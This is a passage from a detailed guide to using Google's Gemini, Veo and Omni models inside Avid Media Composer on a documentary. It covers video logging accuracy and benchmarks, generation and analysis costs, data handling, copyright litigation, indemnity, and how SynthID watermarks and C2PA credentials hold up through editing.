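### What preserving the original protects

Because Modify Video works on a copy, the unaltered interview still exists if the broadcaster objects in six months.

This protects the recording but doesn't stop anyone from using the wrong clip. The bin now holds two nearly identical shots of the harbour master, and an assistant who joins the project in March could easily pick the generated one for the trailer. The editor should give the generated clip a name that makes its origin obvious and record the prompt, the model and the source clip in its metadata.

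The modified clip can also cause trouble at the end of the job. Many productions edit with small, low-quality copies of their footage, then rebuild the finished sequence from the full camera files, a stage called the *conform*. The modified clip has no camera file of its own. If the editor made it from a low-quality copy, the finishing team will have no better version of those two seconds, and they will need the original shot's name and timecode to repair them properly.

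## A hundred hours of unlogged footage described by a model

After two more trips to the fishing town, the crew has a hundred hours of footage instead of sixty, and nobody has logged any of it. Suppose it consists of 1,200 clips averaging five minutes each. One person watching eight hours a day would need twelve and a half days to see it all, without taking notes. The editor remembers a shot of a gull stealing bait from a bucket, but not which day or camera it came from.

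Analyze Video is meant for this situation. The editor selects clips, perhaps one bin at a time, and writes an instruction for the kind of description the film needs.

### How Gemini reads a clip

By default, Gemini processes one frame from each second of video, along with a single-channel soundtrack and a timestamp for every second, according to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*. At that rate, it skips 23 of every 24 frames in a clip filmed at 24 frames a second.

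A neural network turns each frame into *tokens*, the small units in which a model processes pictures, sound and text. Google Cloud's equivalent guide, *Video understanding*, gives a default of 70 tokens per frame for Gemini 3 models. Sound adds 32 tokens a second. Google bills by the number of tokens, which is about 31,000 for a five-minute clip and about 37 million for the hundred hours.

The model then writes its description one token at a time. At each step it estimates

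*p(next token | video, instruction, text so far)*

and picks a likely continuation. The last term causes some trouble. Once the model has written that a man is carrying a net along the quay, "to his boat" is a likely way to finish the sentence, even if the clip ends before he gets anywhere.

A model can process only so many tokens at once, a limit called its *context window*. Google says a model with a million-token window can take up to three hours of video at default resolution, or one hour at high resolution. Google Cloud gives a shorter limit for several models, about 45 minutes with sound and an hour without. Google Cloud's one-hour figure matches the 258 tokens per frame that older models used, so it may be out of date, but a team should still cut very long clips into pieces shorter than 45 minutes.

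Resolution affects how accurately the model reads small text. At 70 tokens a frame, it may detect that a boat has a registration number but misread it. The high-resolution setting uses 280 tokens a frame.

Google Cloud also recommends sending one video per request. If the extension does this, the model describes each of the 1,200 clips without access to the others. It could call the same boat a "trawler" in one clip, a "fishing vessel" in another and a "small ship" in a third, so a later search for "trawler" could miss two of the three clips.

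### What one frame a second misses

The harbour master's wife sits beside him during part of the interview. When he says his brother's name, she glances at the door for 0.4 seconds, from 12:07.3 to 12:07.7 in the clip. The model receives the frames at 12:07 and 12:08, and in both she is looking at her hands. Its description might read "An older man talks about a storm while a woman sits beside him", which is accurate but omits her glance, the best moment in the interview.

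The odds are easy to work out. If a model samples *f* frames a second and an event lasts *d* seconds, the chance that at least one frame falls inside the event is

*P = d × f*, up to a maximum of 1.

At one frame a second, *P* for this glance is 0.4, so the model would miss it six times out of ten. Even a frame that catches the glance shows only a woman facing a door. It takes at least two or three frames to show that she has just turned her head.

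Developers can raise the frame rate. Five frames a second would guarantee two frames inside the glance, but the clip would then use almost four times as many tokens. For fast action, Google Cloud also suggests slowing the clip down before sending it. Avid describes customizable text for Analyze Video but no control over the frame rate, so an editor may have to slow the clip down instead.

Google also has a newer way of reading video that doesn't depend on a fixed rate. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load, and whether to use frames, sound or the transcript. It can go back over a promising few seconds at a higher frame rate. Google's own results show up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy, with the largest token savings on long videos.

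This mode is off by default, and it probably helps more with searching than with logging. A search prompt like "Find the moment when the woman looks at the door" specifies what to look for, but nothing in "Describe this clip" directs the model back to the seven seconds after minute twelve.

Speech is much less affected, because the model processes sound throughout the clip. But Google Cloud warns that the model can make mistakes with sounds other than speech, so it could easily describe a foghorn as a ship's engine.

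### Writing the instruction and finding the result

A bare request to describe the clip tends to produce a pleasant paragraph about a picturesque harbour. The editor needs something closer to what a good assistant would type. One possible instruction is:

"List the place, the people visible, what they do and the shot size. Use the word 'boat' for every vessel, then add the type. Give a time for each new action. Do not guess names, feelings or reasons. Write 'unclear' where you cannot tell."

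The description of the lost shot might then be "Quay, overcast, medium shot. Man in yellow oilskins baits hooks. 03:12 gull takes fish from white bucket. Boat (trawler) behind, number unclear."

The extension adds this text to the clip's existing metadata, so if the camera operator has already typed "Tuesday, Anna's boat", that note stays alongside the model's "boat (trawler)". The two notes may disagree, and the operator, who was there, is usually right about whose boat it was.

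Media Composer displays metadata in the columns of a bin, and editors can search those columns or hide every clip that doesn't match a word. In version 2026.8, Avid (2026) added Choose Bin Column Search to help editors find metadata in large bins. A search for "gull" should now bring up the clip of the gull stealing bait, along with every other clip of a gull in the film.

Gemini measures the times in its description from the start of the video it receives, while camera footage usually has a *timecode*, a running clock stored with each frame. If the interview clip starts at 14:20:00:00, the model's 12:07 corresponds to 14:32:07:00. The editor has to make this conversion unless the extension does it first. If the description had no times, the editor would have to search the whole of a forty-minute clip.

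### Searching by words, pictures and meaning

Media Composer Ultimate already includes two tools for finding dialogue. According to Avid's product page, PhraseFind finds words through transcripts, and ScriptSync syncs video to the text of a script. An editor can type "brother" into PhraseFind to find the places where somebody says it, or click a line of text in ScriptSync to reach the recordings of that line. A documentary has no script, but the team can use an interview transcript in ScriptSync instead.

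PhraseFind needs to index the footage first. Users can include or exclude individual bins from transcription, according to the University of Texas help page *AVID*. Excluding twenty hours of footage of gulls and engines makes sense, because it has no speech to transcribe.

PhraseFind searches dialogue, and nobody says "gull" while the gull is stealing the bait, so finding that shot takes a written description. Descriptions work less well for interviews. One might condense ten minutes to "he recalls losing a relative at sea", and a search for "brother" would return nothing. The transcript has his actual words, so it makes sense to index the interviews with PhraseFind and send mainly the silent footage to Analyze Video.

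Both methods depend on the editor guessing the right word. A search for "lonely" won't find a description that reads "man eats alone in large canteen".

Content Core, Avid's cloud media library, offers *semantic search*, which compares meanings. Avid announced in September that the library would use Google's models to write transcripts and descriptions as media comes in. In a common version of the method, a neural network converts each description into a list of numbers, or *vector*, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The search phrase gets a vector too, and the software ranks clips by

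*similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)*

where *q* is the vector for the search and *d* the one for a description. "Lonely" and "eats alone" should end up fairly close. The weakness is that some clip always comes first in the ranking, even if the library contains nothing suitable. And if the system searches only the text, it can't find a glance that the text leaves out.

RedShark News reported in April that users would be able to search by visual content, dialogue or emotional cues, and that Avid expected this to cut archive searches from weeks to seconds. RedShark also expected this search to come to Media Composer, but it isn't one of Ready to Play's three functions. A small team without Content Core has PhraseFind for searching dialogue and word search for everything else.

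### What tests have found

The number of clips is unlikely to be an obstacle, but accuracy is harder to establish. According to a Google Cloud customer story, a broadcaster's archive team used Gemini 2.0 Flash to catalogue its recordings, including incidental footage such as swimming dolphins, and at the project's peak was processing half a million video segments at once.

Most tests of long-video understanding ask a model questions about a video and count the right answers. *Video-Index* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5, from Google's competitor Anthropic, on about 300 items from each of four such tests, varying the number of frames. The scores are percentages, and the second column gives the score from guessing.

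| Test | Guessing | 32 frames | 128 frames | 512 frames | 600 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 25 | 81 | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 13 | 46 | 58 | 61 | 60 |
| Video-MMMU | 12 | 81 | 80 | 81 | 83 |
| VideoEval-Pro | 25 | 55 | 67 | 76 | 76 |

On two of the tests, the model did almost as well with 32 frames as with 600. A few stills are often enough to tell what a video is about. On VideoEval-Pro, the extra frames raised the score by 21 points. But the score stopped rising at 512 frames, with about a quarter of the answers still wrong, so a higher sampling rate would not fix all the errors.

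*Video-Index* also tested models with the frames out of order. On most of the benchmarks it examined this way, a model kept more than nine-tenths of its score. A good score is therefore poor evidence that a model can follow the order of events, which it may need to do to tell a boat leaving the harbour from one arriving.

*DataVista* (2026) tests models on videos that present data in charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 64.5% and 70.8%, depending on the length of the video, and between 67.0% and 74.9% with subtitles. In two errors that the researchers examined closely, the model had read the numbers on the chart correctly but ignored part of the question. When asked for a rise between January and February, for example, it gave the more prominent figure for the whole year. The model may also skip a condition in an editor's instruction, such as "do not guess names".

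Answering questions is easier than logging in one respect, because the question tells the model what to look for. *NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to Analyze Video. It used 1,000 videos with written lists of events and inserted a clip from a different video into each one. The clip was very similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar to the rest of the video, and it came at the start, middle or end, which gave nine versions of every video and 9,000 in all. The average length was 199 seconds. The models described each video, and another AI model compared the descriptions with the lists.

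Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, but it invented or misreported at least one event in 44.2% of its descriptions and left out at least one in 56.8%. An average of 9.7% of the events it described were false, and it left out 15.3% of the original events and 19.1% of the inserted ones. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, left out 40.1% of the inserted events.

Lee and colleagues attribute the omissions to the models' preference for a coherent story. In a smaller experiment, they showed three open models the inserted clip alone and then within the longer video. All three left out more of the clip's events in the second case. With more frames, one open model left out considerably fewer events, but another left out about three-quarters of the inserted events at every frame count tested.

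These rates are probably too high for a team working now. The examples in Google's guide use Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is several versions newer than the model tested. Lee and colleagues also used an AI model to add detail to their lists of events, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the lists. And real footage rarely switches to another video halfway through.

Still, the inserted clip resembles the unplanned moments that documentary crews hope to film. For example, a wedding party might cross a windy quay during forty minutes of net mending. The shot has nothing to do with nets, but it could well be the one that ends the film. A model that tends to produce a consistent account may leave it out.

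### The shot that nobody finds

Suppose forty clips in the project contain a gull. A search for "gull" returns 34, and 30 of them really have one. Researchers would describe this result with two measures:

*precision = 30 / 34 = 88%*

*recall = 30 / 40 = 75%*

The editor can see the precision right away. Four clips have no gull in them, perhaps because the model mistook a plastic bag for a bird, and closing them takes a minute. But the screen doesn't show the recall, so the editor can't tell that ten clips are missing, and may send someone back to the town to film a gull.

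A false description can do more damage if people rely on it without watching the footage. A producer who plans a scene from the text alone might promise the broadcaster a shot of the harbour master crying when he was only rubbing his eye. One mistake can also cause both problems. If the model describes the gull as a pigeon, the clip turns up in searches for pigeons but not in searches for gulls.

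Software may eventually help with the false details. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) marked the unsupported words in captions for 1,167 videos, then trained a model to find such words. It did much better than models without that training. An editing program could use a similar model to underline doubtful phrases. This wouldn't help with omissions, because there is no text to underline.

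### A spot check before anyone relies on it

The team can measure error rates itself in about a day, and the results are more useful than any benchmark because they come from the team's footage and instruction.

1. Pick 60 clips at random: 20 interviews, 20 pieces of B-roll and 20 observational scenes, where the camera simply follows what people do. At five minutes each, that is five hours of viewing.
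2. Watch each clip *before* reading its description, and write down five things an editor might search for. Someone who reads the description first will tend to notice only what it mentions.
3. Compare the two. Count how many of the 300 items are missing, and how many clips have a false detail serious enough to mislead someone. The wrong person matters more than the wrong shade of jacket.
4. Ask colleagues for 20 shots that they remember from the filming, and have somebody else search for them. This also tests whether people search with the words that the model used.

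Suppose 12 of the 60 clips contain a serious false detail, or 20%. The usual formula for the margin of error is

*margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)*

With *p* at 0.2 and *n* at 60, this gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the true rate is likely between 10% and 30%. If the check finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

Suppose also that 45 of the 300 items, or 15%, are missing. The breakdown by type of footage is more useful than the total. Perhaps 5 of the 100 interview items are missing, along with 10 B-roll items and 30 from the observational scenes, where the action is quick and unpredictable. The team could then accept the descriptions of the interviews and B-roll, and watch all the observational footage. If there are thirty hours of it, an assistant playing it at double speed would need fifteen hours, or about two working days.

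## What a production pays and where its footage goes

An editor can't use the Google models to generate video or log footage until somebody connects Media Composer to Google and agrees to pay. On its launch page, Avid asks for "an eligible Google account". Creamer and Stout, reporting Avid's announcement, specify an eligible Google Cloud billing account.

The second description is the one to plan around. A Google account identifies the person who signs in, while a billing account holds the payment method that Google charges. Ready to Play needs both, so a personal Gemini subscription is not enough. Avid's plans were looser in April, when ProVideo Coalition reported that any Gemini account should work, with details to follow. (In Premiere, Avid's main competitor for this kind of work, users pay for other companies' models with Adobe credits and need no separate account, according to Adobe's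 *Generative Media Tool (beta) FAQ*.)

When someone sets up billing from inside a Google product, Google Cloud immediately activates a paid account and charges all usage to the attached payment method. A freelance editor who does this with a personal card has agreed to pay for any experiments the production runs on that account.

### The price of a harbour

Google sets the charges, and the best guide to them is the price list for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. In Google Cloud's *Avid case study*, Kenna Hilburn, Avid's chief product officer, says Avid embeds that platform in its products. The Veo and Omni prices below come from Google Cloud's late August 2026 list, and the Gemini prices come from its late November list.

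Google charges for Veo by the second of finished video. Omni's price is in tokens, but each second of output uses a fixed number of them, so the sum works the same way:

*cost = price per second × seconds per clip × number of attempts*

A silent 1080p clip from Veo 3.1 costs $0.20 a second, so eight seconds cost $1.60 and ten attempts cost $16. Omni 1.1 Flash uses 8,688 tokens per second of 1080p video, at $17.50 per million tokens. That comes to about $0.152 a second, or $12.16 for ten eight-second attempts. The table gives the price of ten such attempts at each picture size.

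| Model | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, silent | $16.00 | $16.00 | $32.00 |
| Veo 3.1, with sound | $32.00 | $32.00 | $48.00 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, silent | $6.40 | $8.00 | $20.00 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, with sound | $8.00 | $9.60 | $24.00 |
| Omni 1.1 Flash, sound included | $8.11 | $12.16 | $24.33 |

Sound doubles the price of standard Veo at 1080p. Avid's launch page doesn't mention a sound setting, so editors may have to pay for sound they plan to mute. If the extension always requests sound, the ten attempts cost $32. Veo can also return up to four clips for one prompt, and a request for four silent clips at 1080p would cost $6.40.

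Omni's 360p drafts are much cheaper, at $2.70 for ten. Even if Google charged the full 1080p rate to enlarge the draft the director picks, the total would be under $4. The August price list covers Omni 1.1, and version 1.2 may have a different price.

Google charges only for requests that succeed, so a production pays nothing when a server error occurs. A request that returns a clip counts as successful even if the clip is wrong, so the production still pays for one that puts the lighthouse on the wrong side of the quay.

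### What the attempts add up to

A usable eight-second shot on Veo costs $3.20 at the silent 1080p rate if one clip in two is good enough, and $16 if one in ten is. The makers of *Hell Grind* reported 64 generations per finished shot, which would cost $102.40 at the same rate.

*Hell Grind* also shows that a finished film's length is a poor guide to its cost. At Veo's rate, its first 25 minutes would cost $300 if the team had kept every second it generated. The team actually generated roughly 67 hours of footage, which would cost about $48,500. These sums only illustrate the scale, because Higgsfield used other models and had its own costs.

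For a few placeholders, the editor's time is likely to cost more than the video. Suppose the editor earns $60 an hour and spends four minutes on each attempt, writing the prompt, waiting for the clip and watching it. Ten attempts take forty minutes and cost $40 in wages, compared with $16 in Google's fees. A model with a lower price can therefore easily cost more overall if it needs more attempts.

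### The price of removing a microphone

Google charges for both the footage sent and the footage returned when a clip is altered. Input video for Omni counts as 5,792 tokens per second and sound as 32, at $1.50 per million tokens. Ten seconds of the harbour master's interview cost about $0.09 to send, and ten seconds of new 720p video cost $1.01, for a total of $1.10.

The microphone is visible for only two seconds, and sending just those would cost $0.22. Spending another $0.88 avoids a join in the middle of the shot and is probably the best value on the bill.

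### The price of logging a hundred hours

A hundred hours of footage, including sound, comes to 36.7 million tokens at the default rate for Gemini 3 models. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's price of $0.75 per million input tokens, that costs $27.54. Google Cloud's list still gives an older rate of 258 tokens a second for Gemini 2.0, and at that rate the pictures alone would cost about $70 on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

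That is an introductory price. On 1 January 2027, Google doubles it to $1.50 for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. A team with footage ready and time free in December could save money by starting before the increase, but very little.

| Input for 100 hours, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Until 31 December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Default, one frame a second | $27.54 | $55.08 |
| Default, sent as a batch | $13.77 | $27.54 |
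| High resolution, 280 tokens a frame | $84.24 | $168.48 |
| Five frames a second | $103.14 | $206.28 |

Batch processing costs half as much, but the results take longer. Avid doesn't describe a batch option for Analyze Video or a choice of frame rate or resolution, so the first row is the most likely to apply.

Google also charges for the descriptions, at $3.75 per million output tokens, including any reasoning the model generates before it answers. If each of the 1,200 clips gets a 500-token description after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the output comes to three million tokens. That adds $11.25 and brings the job to about $39. After the price rise, the job would cost about $78.

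The choice of model can affect the cost more than the date does. Gemini 4 Argon, a more powerful model, has cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens since a half-price promotion ended on 1 December. If it uses as many tokens as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same job costs about $207.

Long clips can also cost more per minute than short ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs twice as much for every input token in a request that exceeds 200,000 tokens, or about 33 minutes of video. A forty-minute clip costs $0.98 to send whole and $0.49 in total to send as two halves. The Flash models don't have this price increase.

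### One production's bill

Suppose the fishing town film needs twelve placeholders and five alterations, and the team logs its hundred hours once, all before the end of December. The placeholders are silent 1080p clips from Veo 3.1, and the alterations are ten-second 720p clips from Omni 1.1.

| Job | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts each | 64 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve placeholders | $19.20 | $192.00 | $1,228.80 |
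| Five alterations | $5.50 | $55.05 | $352.31 |
| Logging 100 hours, once | $38.79 | $38.79 | $38.79 |
| Total | $63.49 | $285.84 | $1,619.90 |

If every clip came out right the first time, logging would be the largest cost. At ten attempts, the placeholders make up two-thirds of the bill, and at 64, three-quarters. The middle column is a sensible first budget for a documentary like this one. It's small enough that a producer may not ask about it, so the account is worth checking every week.

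The bill excludes the cost of Media Composer, tax and wages. The day-long spot check of the descriptions would cost far more in wages than generating them.

### What leaves the building

The original recording stays on the production's drive, but each use of the extension sends Google the prompt and a copy of any media included with it. The amount varies widely by function. Create Video can work from a sentence alone, though even a sentence can reveal the end of a thriller, such as "the detective finds her sister's body in the boathouse". Starting from a still adds one frame of real footage. Modify Video needs several seconds of picture, and Omni also accepts the sound. Analyze Video may need everything the crew has filmed, including takes in which an actor forgets a line and swears or an interviewee asks to go off the record.

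A hundred hours of footage also takes a long time to upload. If the extension makes small copies at 5 megabits a second, they come to 225 gigabytes and take five hours to upload on a 100-megabit-a-second connection. At 175 megabits a second, the rate of a common Avid editing format, the same footage comes to 7.9 terabytes and takes just over a week. The larger files would not raise Gemini's charge, since Google bills by the number of frames and seconds of sound.

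### What Google may do with it

Most producers first ask whether Google will train its models on their footage. On its developer pricing page, Google promises paying customers that their content is "not used to improve our products". The enterprise tier, which runs on Agent Platform, includes every feature of the paid tier, so the promise should also apply there. But the promise has an asterisk, which is a good reason to have a lawyer read the full agreement before sending Google an unreleased film.

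Google presents this promise as a benefit of paying, which implies that free users don't get it. Ready to Play avoids the problem by requiring a billing account. But if an assistant practises prompts at home and puts a frame from the film into a free Gemini account, the production's agreement doesn't cover it.

A company that promises not to train on footage may still keep it. Companies that run AI services commonly keep some requests for a limited time to investigate misuse, and staff may look at those that an automatic filter flags. A war documentary or a drama with a stabbing could easily set off such a filter. How long the material is kept depends on the service and the customer's contract. The production should find out in writing how long prompts, source clips and results are each kept, and ask whether it can opt out of this logging.

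Google Cloud charges 10% more for its recent Gemini models when customers use a non-global endpoint, which keeps processing in a chosen region. The global endpoint lets Google process a request wherever it has capacity. Keeping the hundred hours in one region would raise the input cost from $27.54 to $30.29, a trivial increase if the broadcaster's contract requires regional processing. However, Avid's launch page doesn't describe a region setting. A rule about where a model processes footage also may not cover where Google stores logs, so the contract needs to address both.

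Some models are still previews, which companies usually offer with fewer guarantees than finished products. On Google Cloud, the standard and Fast versions of Veo 3.1 are finished products, and Lite is a preview. Google Cloud lets customers use Lite commercially, show the results to others and process personal data with it, subject to their agreement and its data processing addendum. Google made Omni 1.1 widely available in August, but *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing*, a guide from the software company eesel AI, lists it as a preview. A production that wants to alter an interview should check that the permissions for Lite also apply to Omni, because the harbour master's face and voice are personal data.

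### Rules for unreleased material

The fishing town film probably has only one broadcaster to satisfy. A studio feature has stricter rules because a leaked scene can spoil an expensive release, and its contracts may forbid sending footage to any service the studio hasn't approved.

Many studios use the Trusted Partner Network to assess how well companies protect unreleased films. The programme is owned by the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the major American studios. Its checks include who can enter the edit room, who can reach the files and how the company's computer network connects to the outside world. The assessment helps a studio decide whether to trust the company with its material, but a good result doesn't give an editor permission to upload a film to Google.

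An assessment of Google's cloud does not cover the whole route. The footage starts on a workstation, passes through Avid's extension and travels under an account set up by someone at the production. A weak password can expose the footage even if Google's cloud is secure. If an editing company has already passed an assessment, installing Ready to Play adds a new way for footage to leave the company, and the studio will want to know about it.

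Some edit rooms have no internet connection, to stop footage from leaving, so Ready to Play can't work there. The team could use a second, connected machine to generate clips from text and bring the results in as files, which sends none of the film to Google. This doesn't help with Analyze Video, because the model has to process the unreleased footage itself. Analyze Video is therefore the hardest function to get approved, even though it saves the most work on a big film.

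### Who answers for what

According to Avid's launch page, customers are responsible for managing their own access, usage and billing with Google and for reviewing the results. Whom an editor contacts first for help depends on what went wrong.

| Problem | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|
| The extension overwrites an assistant's notes | Avid, whose announcement rules this out |
| Google keeps footage longer than its agreement allows | Google |
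| Forty attempts appear on the bill instead of ten | The customer, who controls access to the account |
| An editor uploads a scene against the studio's rules | The customer |
| A generated boat carries a real company's logo | The customer first, though Google promises to cover some copyright claims |
| A false description misleads a producer | The customer, who was meant to check it |

On the fishing town film, "the customer" could mean the production company, the post-production house that owns the workstation, or the freelancer whose card is on the account. If it's the freelancer, the agreement with Google belongs to the freelancer, and the production company may have no right of its own to ask Google what happened to the interview or to have it deleted. So the company should open the billing account in its own name, give the editor access, and remove that access when the job ends.

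## A generated placeholder that stays in the finished film

The five-second generated view of the harbour worked as a placeholder at the Friday screening. The crew has since filmed the real quay, but in drizzle, and the director prefers the dawn already in the cut. Editors call this kind of attachment to temporary music "temp love". The shot stays through four more versions, and by the time the finishing team starts work, nobody remembers that a model made it.

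Avid's launch page is slightly ambiguous about whether a generated placeholder is meant to stay in the finished film. Avid says the goal is not to replace the final creative process, but it lists "stock-style coverage" among the uses of Create Video, and stock footage normally ends up in finished films. Media Composer will presumably export the placeholder like any other clip, so the production has to find it and decide whether it can stay.

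### Who owns the five seconds

American copyright protects only work authored by a human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this by naming an AI system as the sole author of a picture, and lost. Since the Supreme Court declined to hear his case, the law firm Faegre Drinker considers it settled that an AI cannot be the author (*Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?*, 2026). Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), finds no clear threshold in court decisions or Copyright Office guidance for how much a person has to contribute.

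The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author of the result. A prompt conveys an idea, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system decides how to express it. In the Office's view, revising the prompt many times doesn't change this. People can still claim copyright in their own material where it remains recognisable in the output, in their creative changes to the output, and in the way they select and arrange it.

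So how the editor made the harbour shot affects who owns it. If the editor used only a text prompt, the production can claim almost nothing in the clip. If the editor started from the camera operator's frame, the sheds, the lighthouse and the composition come from a picture a person took, and the production keeps whatever rights it has in that picture. The rocking boats and the gulls came from the model. The film as a whole is still protected, because people chose and ordered its shots.

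A case in Colorado may test the Office's position on prompts. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough* reports that he used more than 600 prompts. The Office refused to register the picture, and Allen sued.

Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the picture, and that the Office is therefore holding AI users to a stricter standard. The government replies that his prompts were ideas and that the system made the expressive choices. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, the government also says Allen could have registered his own work in Photoshop if he had disclaimed the generated parts, which he declined to do. The case was still open in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted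 Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). A win for Allen would help someone who spent weeks directing one image much more than it would help an editor who typed three prompts.

Weak ownership rarely matters for a five-second view of a harbour, though the production would struggle to object if another film-maker copied anything the model invented. It matters more in the paperwork, because a distributor usually wants the producer to guarantee ownership of everything in the film. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reports that the Copyright Office also expects applicants to limit their claim to human contributions. A producer needs to know which shots a model made to give that guarantee or limit the claim honestly.

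### Whether the shot copies somebody else's work

A generated shot can also resemble a work that belongs to someone else. Film studios have sued several makers of image and video models, alleging that the companies copied protected films or pictures to train their models and that the models' output reproduces them. The first claim concerns the company that built the model, but the second could also be made against a production that puts the output on screen.

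Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters from franchises such as *Star Wars*, and Warner Bros. followed. Midjourney answers that its system learns patterns and techniques, as an artist does, and that it can't police tens of millions of users. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* also quotes a commentator who argues that a machine's output need not be what the user eventually uses. That argument is fairly useful to an editor who replaces the placeholder before release, but it doesn't help once the clip is in a film that people pay to see.

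The Midjourney case was still in progress this autumn. The company wants to narrow it, relying on a March Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. On 29 September a judge approved the terms on which Midjourney must hand over its training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order to copy all the images and video used for versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control.

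Two other cases concern video models and have survived early attempts to end them:

- In May 2026, a federal judge in California let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. proceed against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the claims cover MiniMax's own infringement and its responsibility for that of others.
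- In New York, a judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action accusing the video company Runway AI of scraping YouTube videos to train its system, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

When a court refuses to dismiss a claim, it finds only that the claim could succeed if the alleged facts are true. None of these rulings decides whether training on films is lawful, and none involves an editor or producer who used a generated clip.

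Writers and artists are suing Google in California over AI training. The suit concerns text and still images, and *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) listed a September date for hearing arguments. In December 2025, Disney also sent Google a letter accusing it of large-scale infringement through models that included Veo. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

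The harbour shot is among the safer cases, because nobody owns the idea of a quay at dawn and the prompt named no film, artist or character. The editor should still check it closely for a company's logo on a hull, a mural on a shed, or a boat that could only have come from a famous film.

### What Google promises to cover

Since 2023, Google Cloud has offered an *indemnity* for its generative services, a promise to defend customers against certain claims and pay what a court awards. It covers claims that Google infringed copyright in training the model. It also covers claims that the output infringes, but only for services on a list that Google maintains, and with several conditions.

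Those conditions suit office documents better than films. Google's standard wording covers unmodified output, but an editor will trim the harbour shot, a colourist will change its colours and someone will add sound. A lawyer should ask Google whether those changes count as modification. The promise also lapses if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, switched off Google's filters, or kept using the clip after receiving a complaint. It excludes trademark claims arising from use of the output in business, so a real company's logo on a generated boat may well not be covered.

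The standard and Fast versions of Veo 3.1 are safer choices than Lite, which is still a preview. For Omni, the production should find the exact version on Google's list and keep a dated copy of the page. Avid's launch page doesn't mention any indemnity from Avid or Google. Only the owner of the billing account could make a claim under Google's indemnity.

### Whether a watermark survives the edit

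If nobody remembers where the shot came from, a watermark in the picture may show that it was generated. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, every video made with Omni carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that people can check for in the Gemini app, the Chrome browser and Google Search. Flowith's *Veo FAQ*, a guide from another software company, says the same of everything made with Veo.

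A simplified watermark shows why such a mark can survive editing. Suppose the software raises or lowers every pixel by half a brightness level out of 256, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. To look for it, a detector multiplies each pixel *y* by its sign *w* in the pattern and takes the average over all *n* pixels:

*score = (1/n) · Σ w · y*

The score is close to 0.5 in a marked frame and close to zero in an unmarked one, where the pluses and minuses nearly cancel. The typical error in the score is *σ/√n*, where *σ* measures how much brightness varies across the picture and *n* is the number of pixels. A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels, so with a *σ* of 40 the error is about 0.04. A score of 0.5 is twelve times that, so the detector is very unlikely to miss a marked frame.

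Editing weakens the signal by removing or changing pixels. Cropping the frame to a tenth of its area raises the error to 0.13, which is still just over a quarter of 0.5. SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but it also spreads its signal across the picture. Google designed it to survive cropping, colour changes, different frame rates and ordinary compression. The harbour shot fills the whole frame, so its mark has a good chance of lasting into the finished film.

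The microphone repair is a harder case. If the editor used a matte to keep only a patch of the modified clip, perhaps 200 by 100 pixels, the error in the simplified version would rise to 0.28. A score of 0.5 would be less than twice the error, which is too little to rely on. Modify Video may therefore be hardest to detect when editors use it most carefully.

A positive result shows that a Google model made or changed the picture, but doesn't identify the user or the prompt. A negative result proves little, because the clip may have come from another company's model. The team should check only the suspect shot rather than upload ninety minutes of unreleased film.

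### Whether credentials survive the edit

Under the C2PA standard, named after the industry coalition that wrote it, software instead attaches a signed record called *Content Credentials* to the file. The record can state what made the clip and what happened to it afterwards. The software calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since.

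The credentials can hold far more information than a watermark, but they're easier to lose. They are normally stored alongside the picture in the file, so a program that decodes the video and writes a new file drops them unless it supports the standard. A program that supports it writes new credentials for the export and lists the old clip as an ingredient.

A reply in *Content Credentials in Premiere*, a thread on Adobe's user forum, says that the beta version of Premiere recognises a clip's credentials on import and embeds them in the output, even when the editor uses only part of the clip. Video platforms also have to support the credentials. Adobe (2025) added support for credentials to Media Encoder, its export program, in April 2025.

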